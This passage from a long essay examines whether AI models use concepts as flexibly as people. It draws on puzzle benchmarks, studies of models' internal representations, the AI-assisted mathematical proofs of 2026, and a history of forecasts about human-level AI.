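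Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one input in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every input, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, so it had evidently worked out some rules reliably. In 70% of tasks it got some inputs right and others wrong, either because its rule was slightly wrong or because it misapplied a correct one. The study compares models only with one another, and people also make mistakes when they fill in ten grids.

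A network with only 18 million parameters, trained from scratch on the three examples for each task, got 17.6% of inputs right. With 24 examples per task, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten inputs in 58.3% of tasks, more than any of the large models. The extra examples would lower its score on Chollet's measure of intelligence, but the improvement shows that much of the difficulty is in learning a rule from so few examples.

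The team recorded each model's activations just after the third example. They then measured how often the activations for two tasks with the same label, such as the same operation, were more alike than those for a task with that label and a task with a different one. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

| Tasks labelled by | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | 18-million-parameter network |
|---|---|---|
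| Operation (recolour, remove, move) | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept ("inside", "count") | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Way of choosing objects | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Layout mattered most in Qwen3.5-27B's early layers, and the operation became more important in later ones. Visual similarity between grids explains little of this, because comparing only visually similar tasks lowered the peak only from 73.4% to 71.6%. The model could therefore place puzzles about "inside" and "above" close together if both required moving an object. This is real abstraction, since the same operation appeared in very different scenes, but the model grouped puzzles less by the concepts the benchmark's designers had in mind.

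It is not clear that people would group the puzzles differently. An independent annotator picked the intended concept for 96.75% of them, but chose from a list of the 16 concepts. Someone sorting the puzzles without a list might also start with what happens to the objects. The result is also only a correlation, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not change the representations to see whether the answers changed.

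### What words bring to mind

Researchers have also compared models with people on ordinary words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words like "justice", an exercise psychologists had used with people. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensation and movement, emotion, social life and verbal association, then compared the models' mix with people's for each word.

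The best correlation between a model and people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were much closer to the frontier than those in most studies of internal representations. The models relied more on verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people.

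The human figures come from comparing group averages, and one person's answers would match the average less closely. A model that answers ten times may be more like one person answering ten times than like a group, so the true gap is probably smaller than the figures suggest. The models' agreement with each other still points to a systematic difference from people.

The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion, morality and so on. The best model reached a correlation of 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models scored higher. Using sparse autoencoders, Chlapanis and colleagues also found features in Google's Gemma models that track dimensions such as the social one, and strengthening these features produced more answers of the matching kind. So the models have much of this information but use it less when nobody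 asks for it. That could matter for analogy, since Mitchell's soft drinks reminded her of the fountain unprompted.

Models that prefer verbal associations can still have other abilities. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a basic Llama model, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, without giving example sentences. Following the rules meant producing text quite unlike ordinary language. In one test, the prompt listed rare letter pairs. When GPT-4o had to write an ordinary English story despite the list, these pairs typically made up 0.2% of those in its output. When the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the share rose to 57%. Seeing the pairs in the prompt cannot by itself explain this difference.

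Some models also produced exact translations into an invented language that shared no characters with the prompt, though the basic Llama model often did poorly. Zimmerman and colleagues make a good case that the meaning of an instruction can override familiar word patterns, but they do not claim that the models understand as people do. They examined only the models' output, so they cannot tell how the models produced it. However, following a stated rule is easier than noticing that a rule no longer fits and finding a sensible way to stretch it.

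### From structure to flexible use

Human-like structure inside a model, such as roles kept separate from the words that fill them, would make its correct answers better evidence of flexible concept use. But the model must also use that structure when the setting changes, and the format-independent attention heads that Opiełka and colleagues found seem to contribute little to models' answers to ordinary prompts.

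A machine could also use concepts flexibly without human-like structure. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a way few people do, but it reuses the same piece of arithmetic in very different settings. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The feature is active in plain sums, when the model predicts the end time of an astronomical observation, and when it works out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. In the journal case, replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

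Most of these experiments test whether a representation stays the same when the words, language or images change, but conceptual slippage requires the concept itself to change in the right way. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) suggests how a network might do both. A concept takes a somewhat different form in each context, but the relations among these forms stay consistent, and the changes from one form to another are also meaningful. A direct test would examine a model as it solves *xyz* to see whether turning "last" into "first" makes it more likely to turn "successor" into "predecessor", as happens in Copycat.

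Outside researchers can't run that test on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because the companies don't release the models' parameters. Apart from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the studies of internal representations used open models, and few of those had more than about 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found clearer shared concepts in the larger models they tested, so the leading models may well have more coherent concepts.

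## What might still be missing, and can present methods supply it?

Counting errors hurt GPT-4's performance on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and letting it run code largely fixed the problem. Other gaps are harder to close. Someone who says that present AI lacks something may mean only that the gap exists, or also that present methods can't close it, or that closing it will take a long time. These claims need separate evidence, because one good idea next year might close a gap that present methods can't, and a gap that they can close might last for decades if the necessary data are expensive.

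"Present methods" here means training large neural networks to predict text, images and other data, training them further with rewards for results that a computer can check, and running them inside software that lets them use tools and keep notes.

### Grounding in perception and action

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning from something other than words, which in people is perception and action. A model trained only on text is in the same position as the person with the dictionary, so if Harnad is right, its concept of a cup or of heaviness lacks something that more text can't add.

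In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Forbus gives everyday examples of knowledge that comes through the body, such as what a playing cat looks like and how many dishes one can safely carry. Mitchell goes further and sees human intelligence as bound up with emotion, desire and a sense of self, as Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

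Both premises are open to challenge. Many people born blind know that orange is more like red than like blue, which they must have learned from what others say. Language can therefore convey much of the structure of a perceptual concept, even if it can't convey the experience. The leading models also now train on pictures as well as text, and when they play ARC-AGI-3, they act and observe the results.

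Some gap with people remained in the models researchers have examined most closely. In *The Grounding Gap*, models asked for free associations mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did. OpenAI's o3 did much worse on the ConceptARC puzzles when it got the grids as pictures instead of numbers. Newer models may do better, but a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a model would know how to carry a full tray through a crowd, because the test's games are tiny worlds in which a wrong move breaks nothing.

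The obstacle here may be money more than method. Voss reports that Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, thinks collecting physical experience with robots is currently too expensive to do on a large scale. This cost is a reason to expect slow progress rather than the failure of present methods, and it matters mainly for concepts that depend on the body. A system can probably understand what a bridge loan is, for example, without physical experience of bridges.

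### Symbols that recombine

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the classic argument against neural networks as models of thought in 1988. It has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts are built from parts, such as "dog" and "chased", which stay the same when the mind rearranges them.
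3. A network without such parts could learn one of the two thoughts and not the other, so it would be systematic only by luck.
4. A network with such parts is a symbol system that happens to run on artificial neurons.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that, either way, networks offer no real alternative to symbols as an account of the mind. But an engineer can accept the fourth step, because if training produces a symbol system inside a network, nobody has to build one by hand. In experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Li and Webb, networks developed abstract roles that nobody had programmed, which makes it hard to argue that networks can't acquire symbols through training.

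Since 1998, Marcus has made a practical version of the argument, which is that networks often fail on cases unlike those in their training. R&D World reports that his examples in an October 2025 lecture included models that could not label the parts of an elephant and models that drew five hands when asked for three. Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, a specialised system that predicts the structure of proteins. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is betting on a single architecture for everything. Marcus replies that the mind has many parts, which work in different ways.

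After the ARC Prize Foundation published GPT-6 Astra's shorthand notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was explicitly building and manipulating symbolic models of the world. He had campaigned for this approach for nearly a decade, often against hostility.

Marcus has a point about the value of symbols. The notes consist of parts with fixed meanings that Astra could rearrange for the next level, and it played far better than the models that explained new games by their resemblance to Tetris. Whether the notes also support his case for hybrids depends on how OpenAI built the system, which the company has said little about. If Astra is a language model with more training of the usual kind, then present methods produced its symbols, and there is less need for a hybrid. If engineers added a symbolic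 component, Marcus was right about hybrids too. We can't tell from the notes alone which is true, because people also do algebra on paper without having algebra built into their neurons.

Marcus called his reaction very tentative and named robustness as the key unknown. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. That autumn's results fit this expectation fairly well, as they were outstanding in mathematics but mediocre on Epoch AI's research tasks.

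### Causal models of the world

A barometer needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. A system that has learned only which events occur together can forecast the storm from the needle. To plan, it must also predict what would happen if it intervened.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that language models lack this knowledge. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts how a situation would change if the agent took a given action. The agent can use these predictions to test plans before acting. LeCun doubts that predicting text can produce a good world model, because writers leave out most of what makes the physical world predictable. They don't usually explain that a pushed glass slides and then falls, for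 example, because readers already know it.

He adds an argument from probability. If every token a model writes has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. By this argument, long pieces of reasoning should almost always fail.

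Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, says in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that AI can now sustain long chains of argument, whereas hallucinations were constant only a year earlier. The OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages. The formula wrongly assumes that errors are permanent, but models now often notice a mistake and go back. In mathematics, they can also use Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects any step that does not follow. A shopkeeper planning a new layout has no such checker, so LeCun's worry applies more strongly there.

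The claim about causes is harder to settle. Text contains many reports of what people did and what happened as a result, and a model can learn from them that tampering with a barometer doesn't change the weather. Forbus's example of common sense is that you can pull with a string but not push with it. This example now appears in so many books that a correct answer to a question about string is little evidence that a model understands causes. Acting in an unfamiliar setting is better evidence. Astra wrote a program to predict the guards' patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 maze. The program was a small causal model of a world Astra had never seen, though that world was far more regular than ours.

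LeCun proposes training networks on video to predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every pixel. Meta tried this with V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. That is far from a general grasp of cause and effect, but V-JEPA 2, like language models, is a large neural network trained to predict. So even if LeCun is right about language models, the solution may be a modest change to present methods and need not take long.

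### Learning from little, and keeping it

According to an estimate Forbus cites, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, trained on as many games as a person would see in about 6,800 years. A new office assistant, by contrast, does not need hundreds of demonstrations to learn a routine task.

A language model still needs an enormous amount of training, but once trained it can now learn a new rule from a handful of examples in its prompt, as the leading models do in ARC-AGI-2. Most of the learning happens before the task begins, and much of it would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's formula.

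Retaining what has been learned is a separate problem. Developers freeze a model's parameters before release, so a concept the model works out in one session is lost by the next unless the harness saves it. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated an argument by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that this limitation is fundamental. As they present it, a language model starts by imitating text that people wrote, which can reproduce what a learner produced but does not give the model the process by which the learner changed. By this argument, neither a longer prompt nor later training with rewards can replace that process. One reader points out that the article left open whether developers could modify the later training to produce a real continual learner, although Byrnes thinks they could not.

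Another reader objected that reward training changes the parameters, so the models learn throughout it, and that companies freeze the parameters afterwards for practical reasons. A business that let its own copy learn on the job would have to repeat that learning whenever it upgraded to a new model. But the speed of learning matters too. A system that learned from experience a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a colleague picks up in five to ten, and few employers would be willing to provide that many.

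External memory already helps. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. That is enough for a game that takes an afternoon, but over months in a job, the difference between models and people may involve more than storage. Forbus distinguishes learning a skill, which improves smoothly with practice, from conceptual change, in which people work through the implications of an idea for weeks or years and sometimes end up seeing the whole subject differently. For example, a note that a customer complained adds a fact, whereas realising that the firm's real customers are the hospitals that pay, not the patients who use the product, changes how one reads every earlier note. A model might manage this by rereading its records, or it might need new parameters. The gap is real, but no one has proved that present methods can't close it.

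### Forming new concepts

The last proposed gap is the ability to form concepts that can't be built from existing ones. Training on existing text gives a model the concepts people already have, and the model can combine these in more ways than anyone has tried. But some advances require a concept that no such combination produces, so a system that only recombines will never make them. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* gives the example of subtracting three from two, which is impossible without the concept of negative numbers. Voss reports that Chollet holds a similar view, that language models can recombine what they have seen but falter on unfamiliar tasks that require genuine abstraction.

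The example also shows the weakness of the argument. One gets negative numbers by counting backwards past zero, which looks a lot like letting an old concept slip. Some Astral Codex Ten readers prefer the term "hyperpolation", meaning the extension of a pattern into a new dimension. Complex numbers would fit, since they add a second dimension to the number line. One reader adds that hyperpolation must be harder for people too, so a machine that is worse at it than at simpler generalisation may not differ from us in kind.

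Mathematics is the best place to look for evidence, because AI has produced so much mathematics and experts can say what was already known. They can also distinguish a proof from a concept. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois explained such results through the symmetries among an equation's solutions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that Galois's framework transformed algebra, while Abel's original proof is almost forgotten.

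### Did the AI proofs of 2026 contain new concepts?

The first famous result, in May 2026, was a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model constructed it with tools from algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry of the question. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the number theorist Arul Shankar credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas", while the mathematician Thomas Bloom finds nothing fundamentally new in the geometry. Both can be right, since seeing that an old tool fits a distant problem is itself original. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, similarly says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the model used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but that no person deserves credit for the solution.

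Other proofs stayed closer to earlier work. Scientific American found surprisingly few new ideas in the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns loops in a network, and described it as getting a bit more out of methods people had already tried.

The Navier–Stokes result shows in more detail how a machine can extend a human idea. The question was whether the equations of fluid flow allow the speed to become infinite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a strategy unlike anyone else's. They built an endless series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combined them into a solution in which the speed becomes infinite. The outside force pushing the fluid was smooth in each layer, as the prize rules require, but not in the combination.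 OpenAI's agents found a cascade that kept the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

At that point Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford could say, in The Straits Times, that AI had not yet made the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. Anima Anandkumar's team at Caltech had solved a simplified version of the problem with a neural network that incorporates laws of physics. She thought OpenAI's system in some sense relied more on people than hers did. Her team still had to design its network.

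There was already some evidence on the other side. In August Claude had made progress on the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* quotes James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, as saying that the problem needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, and the paper proved that they lie in a strip around it. kwnorton (2026) notes in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that the work drew on techniques of Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the work used many things people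 had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

The October release also has a selection problem. OpenAI's agents solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems it gave them, and the company has not published the list of failures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). If AI struggles with problems that call for a new concept, the evidence would be among the other 3,600 or so. The successes are also hard to grade. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) used AI systems to compare the results with the literature. It counts an idea as "new" if those systems found no precedent for it, even when all its parts are classical, so a new combination of known ideas can count as a new idea.

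### The Riemann proof

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts how Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, explained in March 2026 why people prize the Riemann hypothesis. He was fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. That makes the proof that Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge produced in November the most important case.

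Alpöge chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, one of which was new. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov for a related problem. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a value counts as a zero. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent among the whole numbers, so the new argument imitates it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed using √*X* links in the chain for a sum of *X* terms, or 1,000 links for a million terms.

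This account deserves some caution. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*). Keating's first impression was that the proof used completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much was "theory-building" and how much came from existing techniques.

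Since then people have begun to read it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, in which the argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements are in tension, just as a positive whole number divisible by a million cannot be smaller than a million. Elliptic curves and theta functions date from the 19th century or earlier, so on this reading the proof looks more like Tao's new connection than his new type of mathematics. But AI did much of the work on the longer expositions, and no independent group of people has fully reviewed them.

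One sign of a good new idea is that it works on other problems. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to more families of number systems, though its result still assumes three published theorems. A proof that is much longer than necessary is a sign of a missing concept. The first version ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic staff working with Claude cut it to 76,000 in five days. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much AI-written proofs are shortened by stating a fact once and reusing it. They achieve 31% of the possible compression, compared with 73% in the main library of human-written Lean proofs. Choosing which facts are worth stating once is a form of abstraction. Some of the difference may come from editing, since people have polished that library for years and nobody had edited the AI proofs.

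Alpöge thinks the right concepts are still to come. In *After the heroes* (see McBurnett 2026), he takes any real difficulty in the proof as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". So far, AI has found surprising combinations and probably a few new ideas, but mathematicians have not identified anything like Galois's framework in its work, though they may when they have read more of it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would propose insightful definitions within a few years.

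Most people never introduce a mathematical concept, so building theories goes well beyond the ordinary human flexibility that this debate began with. But people do form new concepts in everyday life. A family might invent a word for the hour before dinner when the children get upset, and soon everyone in the house can apply it to a bad afternoon at the office. The proofs provide little evidence about whether models can do this, and even less about whether a model would notice unprompted that such a concept was needed. On Epoch's research tasks, models mostly reused existing ideas.

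### General relativity from what was known in 1911

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, had suggested a direct test of conceptual invention. Researchers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The 1911 date makes the test hard but fair. By then Einstein had special relativity and had noticed that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody yet had the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time. General relativity recombined available parts and is also one of the great new concepts in science, which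 is a good reason not to treat recombination and novelty as opposites.

The system can also use Mercury to check its work, but new concepts often come with no such check. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's sun-centred model, with its circular orbits, predicted the planets less accurately than the old earth-centred one. Training that rewards only immediate, checkable success might have discarded it. This risk is perhaps the best argument that present methods will have trouble with new concepts, although developers could also reward ideas that shorten many proofs at once.

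The test would be difficult to run. A few stray modern sentences in the training data could reveal the answer. The question could also reveal it by pointing to gravity, because Einstein had to discover that gravity was the right thing to rethink. There is also much less text from before 1911 than developers now use, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. A pass would be powerful evidence that AI can form new concepts, but a failure would not show that it uses concepts less flexibly than ordinary people, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

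A recent attempt had the same problem. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have not found one either, and a candidate would need experiments to confirm it.

### What researchers expected in 2025

In a survey of 475 AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. That is the second of the three claims. Someone could give that answer and still expect AGI within five years by another route.

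Marcus gives one reason for such doubts in an R&D World piece. He argues that the link between more data and computing power and better models is only an observed pattern, like Moore's law about computer chips, and that such patterns can stop holding. He cites Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments.

The 76% have not been proved wrong, since neither the ARC Prize Foundation nor most of the experts in this debate accept that AGI has arrived. But the answer depended heavily on what a respondent counted as "current approaches", as OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only six months earlier. If scaling meant making text predictors bigger, the sceptics can fairly say that progress since then also needed reasoning training, tools and better memory. If scaling included more reasoning training, they look too pessimistic about how far it would go. The leading models scored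 below 5% on the new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the month the survey came out, and the best models can now solve nearly all of them.

Voss still cited the 76% in October 2026 as a measure of scepticism. That figure accurately reflects expert opinion from before models could solve those puzzles, win unfamiliar games or prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is a poor guide to what the same researchers would say today.

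## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

People have been forecasting human-like machines for about seventy years, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. The first forecasters expected such machines far too soon, but many forecasters of the past few years have underestimated how quickly AI would advance.

### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

In the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, the young mathematician Marvin Minsky and three colleagues proposed a two-month study by ten people. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of their problems if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. The participants came and went during the summer of 1956 and made no great advance on abstractions and concepts. The meeting's most impressive program, which proved theorems in logic, was one that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had started before they arrived.

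Simon, an economist and psychologist, soon began giving dates for his forecasts. The first four below come from a talk he gave in November 1957 and published with Newell the next year.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996 |
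| Simon, 1957: a computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Programs fooled trained musicians in the 1990s |
| Simon, 1957: "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs" | 1967 | Some did, most did not |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be capable "of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Still not true in 2026 |
| Minsky, 1967: within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | 1990s | Most remained outside it |
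| Minsky, 1970: "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973–78 | Nothing close |

The last forecast appeared in Life magazine, and Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

Simon's forecasts about chess and mathematics were about thirty years early. His forecasts about all human work were more seriously wrong. Tasks people find easy, such as recognising a cup or following a children's story, turned out to be much harder to program than proving theorems or solving puzzles. It had seemed natural to expect programs to do these easy tasks soon, because they could already do things people find hard. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell repeats a joke by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. By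 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Speech researchers kept making this kind of forecast for much longer. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they said so every year for decades. Bill Gates at various times promised mainstream speech recognition by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini writes that meeting the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

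In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 failed, and so did Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

### Hofstadter's hundreds of years

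Hofstadter expected slow progress from the start. When he first learned how computers worked, around 1960, one typing error could ruin a program, and he thought it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind" approached the human level. But he believed a computer could in principle simulate a brain, because a brain is matter that obeys physical laws, and he regarded philosophers like Searle as opponents.

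In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it also had general intelligence. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess expert, had persuaded him that strong players recognize a position as one of a certain kind, which calls for a certain kind of plan. Playing at the top level therefore seemed to require concepts. Deep Blue later beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and in 2014 Hofstadter told a meeting at Google that he had been "dead wrong".

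Another forecast was that a program would need emotions as complex as ours before it could write beautiful music. Hofstadter said he would have staked his life on it. In the 1990s he came across EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program by the composer David Cope that recombined patterns from a composer's works into new pieces. He played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano and was deeply troubled by how good it was. Later, at the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play an EMI mazurka and a little-known one by Chopin. Many of the music faculty in the audience thought the program's piece was the one by Chopin. Hofstadter told the Google meeting that EMI had threatened to destroy what he most cherished about humanity.

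Language models at first reassured Hofstadter. In The Economist in June 2022, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. He concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes". A programmer replied the same month that GPT-3 could identify questions like this as nonsense if the prompt allowed for that answer. GPT-3 may therefore have given a date only because Hofstadter's prompt didn't. His test was too weak to show that GPT-3 had no concepts, though the reply doesn't prove that it had any.

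A year later, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview that systems like GPT-4 were starting to seem as if they might deserve the word "I". He expected AI to become far more intelligent than people soon, though he was torn over whether that meant five years or twenty. He said much the same to the newspaper columnist David Brooks. But in an Atlantic essay that July, he was scathing about a text GPT-4 had written in his voice to explain why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The two opinions are compatible, since someone can find today's output hollow and still be frightened by how fast it is improving.

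### Which premise failed?

Hofstadter said he had never imagined that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. His theory of the mind is largely about loops. But a language model adds each token it writes to its input and reads the result before writing the next, which creates a loop through the text. Reasoning models may go around this loop many thousands of times before they answer, so thought may still need loops.

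The premise that winning at chess or imitating Chopin requires general intelligence was clearly wrong. But that alone was no reason to expect a human-like mind sooner. If a program can win at chess without concepts, its win is little evidence of how soon AI will have them.

The estimate of hundreds of years seems to have depended more on another premise, that people would have to understand how fluid concepts work before they could build a machine that had them. Copycat was an attempt to do that for a tiny domain. The mathematician Jack Schwartz had put human-like AI "one hundred Nobel prizes away", which makes sense only if science has to explain the mind first. The Dartmouth proposal rested on a similar idea, that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The optimists expected to find such descriptions quickly, while Hofstadter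 expected it to take centuries. Training large networks largely avoided the need for them. For example, the attention heads that let Llama separate the roles in an ABA pattern from the words that fill them developed in training, without anyone having to design them.

This does not affect Hofstadter's main claim, that human intelligence depends on fluid concepts. His change of mind is weak evidence that GPT-4 had such concepts, because the language models of that time could solve hardly any ARC-AGI puzzles.

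### Mitchell's judgement of 2021

Mitchell wrote in 2021 that "no current AI system is anywhere close" to forming human-like abstractions or analogies. This was a judgement about AI at the time, and the evidence from then supports it. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and that GPT-4o, after years of building larger models, reached only 5% in 2024. If scores had kept rising at that rate, a model would have reached 75% in about 2080.

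OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the test's public training puzzles, so some of the improvement came from practice. Chollet still said it could adapt to new tasks in a way GPT models never had, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. Six months earlier, he had said on a podcast that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, by drawing money and attention to language models.

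Scores on these puzzles have since risen to 98.5%, so Mitchell's sentence would be wrong today if it were about puzzle performance. It may still be right about human-like abstraction, because she and her colleagues found unintended rules behind many correct grids. Her doubt that more data alone would teach models like GPT-3 to abstract has held up fairly well, since the big jump in scores came with reasoning training. But anyone who took "not anywhere close" to mean "not for decades" was badly misled.

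### Kurzweil's date and Kapor's bet

Kurzweil has predicted since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000 that no machine would pass by then. The bet is registered with the Long Bets project, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity.

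The two men wrote much stricter rules than Turing's. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with the computer and with each of three people. To win, the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as good as that of two of the three people. Kapor thought a machine would fail because human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, and reading about them would not be enough to fool a careful judge.

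In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a shorter test. Judges typed to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, they chose it 73% of the time. That is strong evidence that machines can pass for human in casual conversation, but it does not settle the bet. Two hours gives a judge far more time to ask about a childhood, return to an earlier answer and find a contradiction. The machine could also fail by revealing that it knows more or thinks faster than a person.

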